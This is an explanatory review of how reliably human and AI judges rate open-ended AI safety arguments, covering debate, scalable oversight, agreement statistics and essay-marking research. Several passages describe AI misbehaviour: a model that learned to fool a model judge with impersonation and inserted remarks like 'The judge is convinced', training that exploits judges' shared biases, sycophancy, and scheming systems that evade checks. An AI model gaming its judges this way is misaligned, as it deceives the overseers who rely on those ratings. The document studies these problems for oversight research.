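# How reliably can non-expert judges rate open-ended arguments about AI safety?

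## What the judges are asked to do, and what counts as reliable

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of its output is easy to check, such as code or a count of how often a model refuses a dangerous request. Much of the rest is argument, such as essays on whether AI systems will seek power, plans for experiments, and reviews of the evidence that a new model is safe to release. Someone has to judge how good these texts are. The judge (or rater) may be a person or an AI model, may score a text or choose between two, and often knows less about the question than the author does.

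### Three kinds of text

A critique is an argument against a stated position. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated critiques on AI risk, decision theory and philosophy for how badly each one damages its target. The collection held 1,461 critiques by August 2026, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). In one example from the rating instructions, the position is that an AI can remember everything, and that this makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. The critique is that a perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and it describes an agent that remembers a lot and is fairly harmless. A careful judge should find that this does very little damage to the position, even though it sounds convincing, because the position said only that such agents are "potentially"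 dangerous.

The judge of a research proposal has to guess whether a project that nobody has carried out would be worth the time. In a small trial in December 2025, Baig, Joren and Benton entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection meeting for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic (*TASTE*, 2026). The selectors did not know that an AI had written them. One proposal, "Structural Interventions for CoT Faithfulness", concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The project would test whether changes of format, such as breaking a question into smaller ones or telling the model to check its work, make the written reasoning more faithful without retraining. The selectors ranked this proposal last and the other 37th out of 74.

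In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and illustrated it with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Without Bob's answer, the judge would have picked Alaska. In a longer example, from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restrained an existing market or amounted to exploratory research. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

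### Why there is no answer key

Experimenters choose questions with known answers, like the one about supersonic aircraft, so that they can score the judges. In the debates that would matter most for safety, nobody can safely check the answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model is to whether the next AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). To check directly, someone would have to put the new system where it could do serious harm and watch what it did. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then argue about what the results show.

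Running a proposed project would test only part of its value. It would show whether the format changes work on a benchmark, but not whether the result mattered for the safety of later systems or whether the same people would have done better with another project. Two of the researchers who rated proposals for Baig and colleagues disagreed over this kind of question. One valued a project as the simple, foundational first step, while the other marked it down as unoriginal. They essentially kept their rankings after discussing it, and it is hard to name an experiment that would have changed either researcher's mind.

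Cooper and colleagues call these questions conceptual, meaning that they have no ground truth anyone can realistically obtain and no widely accepted method of settling them, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. A standard example is whether humans have free will. Questions that aren't conceptual include whether a chemical causes cancer and whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that they list as a counterexample, is true. A proof would settle the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians or a computer could check it step by step. There is no such procedure for checking a critique of an essay on AI risk. Many real questions are only partly conceptual. To judge a proposal, for example, someone needs a view on both whether a technique will work and whether it would matter if it did.

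The idea that argument makes progress where proof is unavailable rests on a narrower claim, that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues use utilitarianism as an example. Few people could establish whether the theory is right, but most could see that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare loses nearly all its force against an author who restricted the theory to finite cases. As evidence for the claim, they point out that both sides of a philosophical dispute often agree on which arguments are important, although they never settle the dispute. This is some evidence that judges can agree about arguments, but it doesn't show that the assessments they agree on are right.

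Some judgments are reliable even without an answer key. People can recognise a bus in a picture, though hardly anyone can write down the criteria for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues therefore have a separate category for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. They place much of alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) in this category.

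### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert judge knows less about the question than the author of the argument. Some non-expert judges are lay people. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people without expertise in the subjects, which included mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Others are researchers judging work outside their specialty. The ten people who rated proposals for Baig and colleagues had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, but sometimes had to do this. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) treats this as normal for experts, who know one narrow field and can give only a weak signal on a task that reaches beyond it.

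A judge may also be a weaker model, but calling it "non-expert" can mislead. "Weaker" usually means that the model scores lower on general benchmarks, and such a model may already have learned the answer. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 served as the weaker judge and picked the correct statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate. The researchers think the facts were probably in the models' training data. The lay people in their main debate experiment started at 41%, although the researchers had arranged for roughly half of the human judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic.

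Finally, even a leading specialist is a non-expert when facing a system that knows more than any human. Researchers cannot yet study this situation directly across most of AI safety, so they study a smaller version of it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the model's capability falls between that of two groups of people. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge and cannot reliably oversee the model without help. The experts can, and they check how well the non-experts did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to users who request software in plain language and cannot check what they get. The design is sensible, but it assumes that the gap between a lay person and a specialist resembles the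 gap between a specialist and a superhuman system, even though only the first case has a human expert who knows the answer.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. When developers can do a task themselves, they can train a model by demonstration. When they can't, they may still recognize good work, as with a robot's backflip, and reward the model for it. Irving and colleagues considered harder tasks, where a human may not notice a subtle flaw in the answer. They proposed having a second AI point out the flaw and the first one reply, until the dispute comes down to something a human can judge. A novice at the board game Go cannot assess a champion's move, but can see who has the higher score when the game ends. Whether arguments work like Go depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting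 a lie, which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to test.

Other proposals divide the work differently but still ultimately depend on someone's verdict. Bowkis and colleagues object that current schemes assume a single human can judge each piece of the work clearly and correctly, while in alignment research some pieces will remain so hard that experts disagree about them. Once a model is in use, the human often has even less help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens the position of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to that of a judge in consultancy, where a single advocate argues for a single answer that may be wrong. The paper offers mathematical guarantees for such exchanges, but one of the numbers they require is how often the human carries out a check incorrectly, which has to be measured by testing judges.

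### Quality, bias and noise

Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, has a simple way of describing what goes wrong in a rating:

rating = quality + the judge's own bias + noise

A rating combines the quality of the text with two kinds of error, bias and noise. Noise is error that would change if the same judge rated the same text on another day, while bias would stay the same. Bias may apply equally to every text, as when a judge marks everything half a point too low, and then it doesn't change the ranking. It may also depend on the text, as when a judge gives extra credit for fluent prose, and then it can change which text wins. The textbook true-score model has only two terms, true score and noise, because it defines the true score as the average over infinitely many repeated ratings. A judge's permanent preference for fluent prose would then count as part of the true score, which is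 a good reason to give bias its own term.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows how easily the terms are confused. Two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions, 50 times over. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in the scores, and differences between repeated scores for the other 44.7%. The paper attributes the larger share to real differences in quality, but the experiment cannot establish that, because a model that consistently favoured long answers would also add to the 55.3%.

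Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same text agree. Validity is how far ratings track the quality they are meant to measure. Suppose that two judges share a weakness for fluent prose, and that quality, fluency and noise are unrelated to each other. Write Q, F and E for how much each of them varies across the ratings (their variances). The correlation between the two judges is then

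reliability = (Q + F) / (Q + F + E)

and the correlation of either judge's ratings with quality is

validity = √( Q / (Q + F + E) )

Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be.

| Judges | Q | F | E | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved by fluency, varied texts | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Swayed by fluency | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Unmoved by fluency, similar texts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

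When the same fluent prose fools two judges, they agree with each other but are both wrong. Someone who saw only the ratings would find an agreement of 0.80 between the judges swayed by fluency and 0.50 between the unbiased judges of similar texts, and would wrongly trust the biased pair more. Adding judges does not reveal the problem, because averaging their ratings reduces noise but not the shared bias. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that, in practice, the best small model judges share most of their mistakes.

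The two rows for unbiased judges differ only in how much the texts vary in quality. The judges' noise is the same in both, but the greater variation raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.80. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against mistaking a statistic about the bank of responses for one about the judge. A reliability figure from one collection of arguments may not carry over to another.

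Unreliable ratings are a real problem because noise limits validity, but removing the noise is not enough to make ratings valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues against treating reliability as the main limit on model judges. It distinguishes keeping a verdict the same after an edit that should not matter from changing it after an edit that should. A judge that ignored the text would keep its verdict the same after every edit, including those that should change it.

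Ratings of critiques and proposals can only be checked against other people's ratings. Baig and colleagues say they have to use human judgment as ground truth, even though humans often disagree. Debate experiments can measure whether the judge was right, but they use questions of settled fact. The evidence on open-ended arguments therefore shows how often judges agree, while most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from factual questions.

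### Essay marking, the closest studied case

Examination boards face a similar problem when they mark essays. Essays are open-ended and have no answer key, and a large examination needs many markers, who may disagree. Because the results can decide whether a student gets a university place, researchers have studied essay markers for about a century, far longer than anyone has studied judges of AI safety arguments.

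The comparison needs some care because marks can serve different purposes. Cooper and colleagues mention a collection of expert-rated essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and note that the ratings mainly assess language ability. Fluent prose is part of the quality a language test measures, but it is a source of bias when judges rate arguments about AI risk.

Markers also usually know more than the candidates. An examiner can recognise a false claim about the causes of a war from memory, but a lay judge mostly can't do the same with an alignment argument. Candidates do learn what examiners like, but they write only a few essays for a stranger. A model in training may produce thousands of answers for one judge, and the training reinforces whatever scored well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model that learned, when it argued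 unopposed before a model judge, to use impersonation and to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". A human could spot those tricks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the lasting damage to be subtler, because training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. In the model of ratings above, training raises the rating by improving quality or by exploiting the bias, whichever is easier. Essay candidates exploit that bias much less, so error rates from essay marking are more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

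## Agreement statistics and what they hide

Researchers measure reliability by having two or more judges rate the same texts and comparing the ratings. They can use any of several formulas, and the same ratings can look excellent under one and poor under another.

### Matches and chance

Percent agreement is the share of texts on which two judges give the same label. It estimates how often a second judge would reach the same verdict, but it can be high even when the judges never read the texts. If two people toss coins to decide which of two research proposals is better, they agree half the time. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on 53% of such choices before discussing the proposals, hardly more than by chance.

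Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without reading the texts. It is calculated by multiplying the two judges' rates for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. If each researcher picks the first proposal half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 53% agreement gives a kappa of 0.06.

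Cohen's kappa suits two judges and labels with no order. On a five-point scale it counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is often the squared difference between the two scores, so scores of 1 and 5 receive sixteen times the penalty of scores of 4 and 5.

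Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more judges who assign unordered labels. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but observed agreement is the share of pairs of judges who agree on a text, averaged over all texts. Chance agreement is each label's share of all ratings, squared and summed over the labels. Every text needs the same number of ratings, but different judges can rate different texts.

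Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (average distance between ratings of the same text) / (average distance between ratings drawn from the whole collection)

Researchers can compute Krippendorff's alpha for any number of judges, even when some judges skipped some texts. They choose a measure of the distance between ratings that fits the scale. Allowing for skipped texts helps with collections like Cooper and colleagues' critiques, where 2,140 ratings are spread unevenly among the arguments.

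People usually interpret the results with one of two sets of cut-offs. In 1977 the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, recommended relying on data only when alpha reaches 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80.

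The cut-offs for acceptable agreement are conventions, and they can conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had two AI models score 100 sentence completions from 0 to 10 for how well aligned they were. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.627, below his minimum for even tentative conclusions. Sorting the same scores into three bins gave a weighted kappa of 0.651, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. Neither set of cut-offs accounts for the consequences of a wrong rating, which someone deciding whether to trust a safety argument needs to know.

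### When almost every text gets the same label

Suppose two judges read the same 100 arguments. They agree that 90 are unsound and 2 are sound. They disagree on the other 8, with each judge calling a different 4 sound.

| | Judge B: unsound | Judge B: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: unsound | 90 | 4 |
| Judge A: sound | 4 | 2 |

Two judges can agree on 92 of 100 arguments and still have a low kappa. If each judge calls 94 of the arguments unsound, chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Statisticians call this effect of lopsided ratings the prevalence problem. If the 92 agreements had been on 46 sound and 46 unsound arguments, with the same eight disagreements, kappa would have been 0.84.

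Some critics consider this a defect of kappa, since the judges disagree equally often in both cases. However, the low figure reflects how little the judges agreed on which arguments were sound. Each judge rated six arguments as sound, and only two were the same. Someone who hired these judges to find the few good arguments in a large pile would get quite different lists from them. But a kappa of 0.29 doesn't prove that the judges are careless, because they might do much better on a more balanced pile. It is best to publish the table of counts, so that readers can work out both figures.

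In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers checked 200 of the agents' actions. One marked 197 correct and 3 uncertain, and the other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect. They agreed on 95.5% of the actions, but kappa was only 0.173 because chance agreement was 94.6% (0.985 × 0.96). These counts mean that at least one reviewer had doubts about nine actions, and both had doubts about only two of them. The paper doesn't use these labels as a validated measure. When the same reviewers judged safety, they agreed only slightly more often, on 98.5% of the actions, but kappa was 0.794 because both picked out the same six actions as safer than the alternative.

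When a paper gives only percent agreement, readers can often roughly correct it for chance. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), two model judges decided whether AI models had adequately defended their reasoning about a set of dilemmas. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time, and 18.2% of the defences failed. If each judge failed about that share of the defences, chance agreement was 0.818² + 0.182², or 70%, and kappa was about 0.65. The judges agreed much more often than they would have by chance, but the 89.6% figure makes their agreement look stronger than it was.

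### The same ranking with different scores

Researchers often report a correlation for scores on a scale. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two judges' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation on ranks. Kendall's is calculated from every pair of texts and, if there are no ties, equals 1 − 2e, where e is the share of pairs that the judges put in opposite orders.

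All three correlations stay the same if one judge is harsher than the other by a constant amount. Suppose judge A scores four arguments 1, 2, 3 and 4, and judge B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each correlation is a perfect 1, although the judges are a full point apart on every argument. If the pass mark is 3, A passes two arguments and B passes three.

The intraclass correlation can reveal the gap. It divides the variance of the scores into a part T from differences between texts, a part J from differences between the judges' averages, and a remainder E. There are two main versions:

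consistency = T / (T + E)

absolute agreement = T / (T + J + E)

In the example, T is 1.67, J is 0.5 and E is 0, so consistency is 1 but absolute agreement is 0.77. If the arguments were closer in quality, so that A gave 2, 2, 3 and 3 while B gave 3, 3, 4 and 4, absolute agreement would fall to 0.40 with the same one-point gap between the judges. When a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether a difference in severity counts as error. Many-facet Rasch models, which estimate each judge's severity, can correct for such a difference once someone has noticed it.

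Schreiber and Goldstein compared two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, as judges with the same instructions. Their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 but were 2.27 points apart on average. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, while Haiku did so for 39%. When Haiku scored the completions three times, its intraclass correlation with itself was 0.977. Haiku was very consistent, but that figure alone hides how much the scores depended on the choice of judge.

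Ignoring severity is sometimes the right choice. Cooper and colleagues mainly want to know whether a model can tell better critiques from worse ones, and measures of absolute error can reward the wrong skill. If every human rating is 0 or 1 and a model gets 80% of them right, its mean squared error is 0.20 when it answers 0 or 1, but about 0.16 when it answers 0.17 or 0.83, although it understands the arguments no better. On their data, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a judge who gave every critique the average score. For ranking, they therefore count the pairs of critiques that a model puts in the wrong order and weight each mistake by the gap between the human scores, since it hardly matters which of two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 comes first. A ranking is enough for choosing the best of several proposals, but deciding whether a safety case is good enough to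 release a model requires an absolute score.

### Agreeing on whether, but not on how much

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. A model judge scored 8,830 replies from 1 to 5, and five people rated 73 of them as a check. In the first version of the paper, Keough reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three of the raters and took it as confirmation that sycophancy was well defined. Keough has since withdrawn the figure because no grouping of the raters reproduced it from the released data. It seems to have come from an early draft in which three raters judged 18 replies, after Keough had excluded a fourth who agreed with no one. Excluding such a rater would raise agreement regardless of what the panel was rating.

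The paper now reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.58 for the yes-or-no verdict, based on nine of the ten pairs of raters. In the tenth pair, one rater gave all 18 shared replies the same label, and Keough treats kappa as undefined. Cohen's formula would usually give 0 here, because the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance both equal the share of replies to which the other rater gave that label. Kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0) only if the other rater also gave every reply that label, which would be perfect agreement. Counting the pair as 0 lowers the average to 0.52. Neither treatment can show whether the rater wasn't paying attention or the 18 replies really were alike.

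On the 1-to-5 scores, average kappa across all ten pairs was only 0.21. The raters agreed moderately on whether a reply was sycophantic, but poorly on how sycophantic it was. Part of the drop may be due to the formula, since ordinary kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement. Rank correlation doesn't have that problem, but the model judge's sycophancy scores still had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human averages, even though its verdicts matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.78.

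This evidence is weak. Keough was one of the raters, and three of the others were family members. The consensus found only nine sycophantic replies, so a judge who called every reply fine would have matched it 88% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.78 runs from 0.42 to 1.00. And the model judge's verdict recorded whether a reply refused the user's request, which isn't quite the same as whether it flattered the user.

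Two unrelated studies found a similar pattern, however. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, a person and a model judge could easily tell whether part of a question had been answered, but both had trouble telling a plain answer from one that slightly strengthened the claim. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compared a model judge with five human annotators. Where all five agreed, the model scored 0.93 on yes-or-no verdicts but 0.63 on a graded scale.

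The difference matters for arguments about AI safety because many of them fall between worthless and decisive. Cooper and colleagues found it harder to settle on a strength rating between about 0.2 and 0.8 than near the ends of the scale. When two raters differed by less than 0.3 in that range, they occasionally could not find a concrete reason for the disagreement. A high kappa for "does this critique succeed at all?" is therefore weak evidence that judges can weigh one moderately good critique against another.

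### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is easy to measure, but what matters for supervising AI is how often the judges are right. With some strong assumptions, it is possible to get from one to the other. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, that each judge picks it with probability p whichever one it is, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

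a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that the judges do better than chance, gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The table applies this to three agreement rates that Baig and colleagues reported.

| Choices between proposals | Agreement | Accuracy if errors are independent | Error correlation that gives the same agreement at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 0.06 |
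| Choices made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Choices in the final benchmark | 77% | 87% | 0.54 |

The implied accuracies are encouraging but imprecise. Judges who agreed 53% of the time, little more than chance, could each be right 62% of the time, because two fairly poor judges often disagree even when one of them is right. But when agreement is near 50%, a small change in it greatly changes the implied accuracy. With only 370 comparisons, the 53% has a margin of error of at least five percentage points, so the implied accuracy could be anything from 50% to 70%.

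The larger problem is that judges share errors, as when the same fluent prose fools both of them. If c is the correlation between the two judges' errors, the agreement rate becomes

a = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − c)

If the correlation c is 0.3, agreement of 77% implies an accuracy of 79%, compared with 87% if c is zero. If c is 0.54 (last column of the table), the same agreement implies an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. Nobody can calculate c from the agreement rate, because that would require knowing which judgments were wrong. Some positive correlation seems likely, because researchers in the same field read the same papers and often learn from the same people. The figures in the third column are therefore best read as optimistic estimates.

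*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) used the consensus among several AI models to estimate how accurately each one judged debate contributions. The models often agreed strongly, partly because some came from the same family, but the estimates didn't reliably match the official scores. The gap was largest for Quality, the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should try to say what is true.

Equal accuracy is also a doubtful assumption. The labels in the final benchmark came from researchers who reported strong confidence, but Baig and colleagues checked them against scores from other researchers, who had not necessarily reported the same. If the labels were right 95% of the time, the other researchers would need to be right only 80% of the time to produce the same 77% agreement. The check also often combined one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second,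 so differences in how harshly they scored probably lowered agreement. Agreement was 83% on pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition. Finally, the derivation assumes that one proposal is in fact better, but researchers who value novelty and importance differently may have no common standard that would make one of them wrong.

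### The agreement ceiling

Benchmarks for model judges use human ratings as the answer key. Since people make mistakes, even a judge that always picks the better proposal would disagree with some of the key. The agreement ceiling is the score this perfect judge would get. If 87% of the ratings are right, the ceiling is 87%.

This ceiling is higher than the agreement between two humans, because both humans make mistakes. In the proposal benchmark, another researcher would match the labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the ceiling is about 87% under the assumptions above. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Of the 40 points between that and a perfect score, about 13 are out of reach for any judge who doesn't copy the labellers' mistakes.

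If the raters have no shared bias, the ceiling on a model's correlation with their ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score on the collection of rated critiques is its Pearson correlation with the average human rating, multiplied by 100. A model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would therefore lose no points. Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 85, which would correspond to a reliability of 0.72. These critiques make up 60% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index, and the rest is tests on which a model can score 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

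A ceiling on agreement is an estimate, and more careful rating can change it. In an earlier version of the collection, Cooper and colleagues had several people rate 52 critiques and discuss them for seven to eight hours, then treated the average of the final ratings as the truth. A judge who gave exactly those averages would have differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by 0.126, on a weighted measure of error where 0 is a perfect match. After Cooper double-checked most of these ratings, the difference fell to 0.079, so more than a third of the seemingly unavoidable disagreement disappeared. Cooper had not yet seen the other people's ratings but did have model judges' ratings available. GPT-5 differed from the first ratings by 0.206, well short of the ceiling, but a slightly better model might have seemed to reach a ceiling that was only due to hasty rating. Averaging several judges also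 raises the ceiling, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much.

The ceiling also differs from text to text. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed human ratings of computer code and its descriptions. For one measure of how well summaries described the code, alpha was a respectable 0.75 overall but 0.01 on the small minority of summaries where all three raters gave different scores. Nearly half of the messages explaining changes to code fell into the most contested group, where alpha was between 0.24 and 0.40.

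On contested texts like these, a model judge can appear to beat humans without being any better. Researchers often compare the model with the median of several human ratings, but compare the humans with each other one at a time. The median is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to match. He et al. instead compared each human with the median of the others. Measured this way across all texts, the best model judges from the original studies scored below the humans on all three benchmarks.

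The way researchers select contested texts also makes the model look better than the human raters. They pick texts on which those raters disagreed, which guarantees low agreement among them, but they don't use the model's ratings in the selection. When He et al. put a held-out human in the model's place on the contested code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage over the other raters.

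## What expertise and training change in a judge

Researchers have tried to reduce disagreement among essay markers by choosing markers who know more and by training them. Training made the markers more consistent, while their professional background mattered less than examination boards had assumed. It is less clear that the same holds for arguments about AI safety, because non-expert judges may not understand them, whereas essay markers nearly always understand the essays.

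### Fifty-three readers without instructions

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 people grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They gave the readers no common standard because they wanted to know how opinions differ when nobody controls the grading.

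The 53 readers gave 94% of the 300 papers at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five different grades. This spread exaggerates the disagreement, because with so many readers a few eccentric grades are enough to fill most of the scale. But the median correlation between two readers, which doesn't depend on the size of the panel, was only 0.31. The square root of that figure, about 0.56, estimates how well a typical reader's grades would have correlated with the average of a very large panel of similar readers.

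Expertise made a small difference. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, as one would expect if everyone was aiming at roughly the same standard and the teachers came closer to it. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to a single reader. Much of the rest came from a shared sense of which papers were good and from five "schools of thought" that emphasized different qualities. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists these qualities as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor.

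### What training fixes

In 1992 Elana Shohamy and colleagues compared ten experienced teachers of English as a foreign language with ten lay native speakers, training half of each group. According to a review by Meadows (2006), *Can We Predict Who Will Be a Reliable Marker?*, all four groups of five reached fairly high reliability, but the trained groups did better, and background had no significant effect. Attali (2016), in *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, points out that the study reported how well raters agreed within each group, but not how well each rater agreed with all the others. The lay raters could therefore have agreed with each other while using a different standard from the teachers.

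Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters before and after training. The raters scored overlapping sets of essays, 60 in all, from a university English placement exam. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent. Afterwards the two groups were closer together and most raters were more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Training improved each rater's consistency more than it improved agreement between raters. Eckes cites several other studies in which differences in severity remained after training, and one in which they lasted for three years.

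Training makes each examiner more consistent, which reduces the kind of error that is hardest to correct afterwards. Examination boards can adjust the marks of an examiner who is always two points too harsh, but as Meadows notes, they can't do that for one who is harsh on some days and generous on others.

More practice after training seems to add little. In Davis (2014), experienced teachers scored a speaking test. Their severity and consistency were already acceptable in the first session, before they had seen the rubric, perhaps because they had example responses to compare with. Training improved their agreement with each other and with established reference scores, but further experience had little effect on how they scored.

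### What a marker's background changes

In 1959 Diederich proposed that American schools pay "college-educated housewives" to help mark essays so that teachers could assign more of them. British examination boards became interested in lay markers decades later, when they ran short of teachers willing to mark.

For *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?* (2009), Royal-Dawson and Baird gave 57 markers two days of training for a national English test taken at age 14. All had a degree in English, but they differed in how much they had taught and marked. They then marked the work of the same 98 pupils and received feedback on an early sample. The table gives each group's average correlation with the chief marker and how often its members placed a pupil at the same level as the chief marker did.

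| Markers | Number | Whole test | Shakespeare reading | Shakespeare writing | Same level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English graduates | 17 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Trainee teachers | 16 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 61% |
| Teachers | 15 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 63% |
| Experienced markers | 9 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 59% |

The graduates were significantly less reliable than the experienced markers on both Shakespeare tasks, but not on the general reading and writing tasks. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that the teachers knew what to expect of pupils who had taken that course. The graduates also varied more in reliability. On Shakespeare writing, the least reliable graduate had a correlation of 0.53 with the chief marker, compared with 0.75 for the least reliable experienced marker. No group was significantly better at assigning levels. Even the experienced markers, whose marks correlated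 highly (0.92) with the chief marker's, assigned a different level to two pupils in five.

The chief marker's marks counted as correct by definition, since the examination had no higher authority. The study therefore shows how well people can learn to mark like one expert, but it can't show whether that expert was right.

In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington compared 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects, who marked parts of 199 scripts from an English exam taken at 16. Overall the groups were equally accurate, though the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. QCA, the public body then responsible for England's school tests, reported in *Research into marking quality* (2009) that a study by Meadows and Billington for the national testing agency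 had found no justifiable reason to consider background when recruiting examiners. QCA still gave priority to qualified teachers.

A test of marking ability may be more useful than a list of qualifications. Attali recruited 48 people online, with no qualifications required, and trained them for about half an hour by having them score 20 essays and showing them the correct score after each one. Only 18 reached the pass mark, and 14 of these scored another 100 essays. Their median correlation with the "true" scores was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the 16 experienced raters whose averaged scores served as the true ones. The two groups' scores predicted the same students' results on a different essay equally well. Among the 14, points earned in training correlated 0.73 with later accuracy, whereas self-reported grading experience had not significantly predicted success in training. Attali had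 no untrained comparison group, so it is unclear whether those who passed learned the standard in training or could already apply it.

### From essays to arguments

Some essay tasks come close to judging critiques. In one admissions test for management degrees, candidates read a short argument and write an analysis of it. Meadows reports that in 1998 Donald Powers and Melvin Kubota trained inexperienced markers to score these essays with high accuracy, and found signs that people with better logical reasoning were more accurate. Kathryn Ecclestone studied the marking of much longer work, following nine university lecturers who double-marked 45 dissertations over two years. Moderation changed the novices' marks less often than the experts', and the changes to the experts' marks more often moved a student by a whole degree class. With only nine lecturers, these differences may be due to chance,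 but they are little evidence that experience makes people agree about long, original work.

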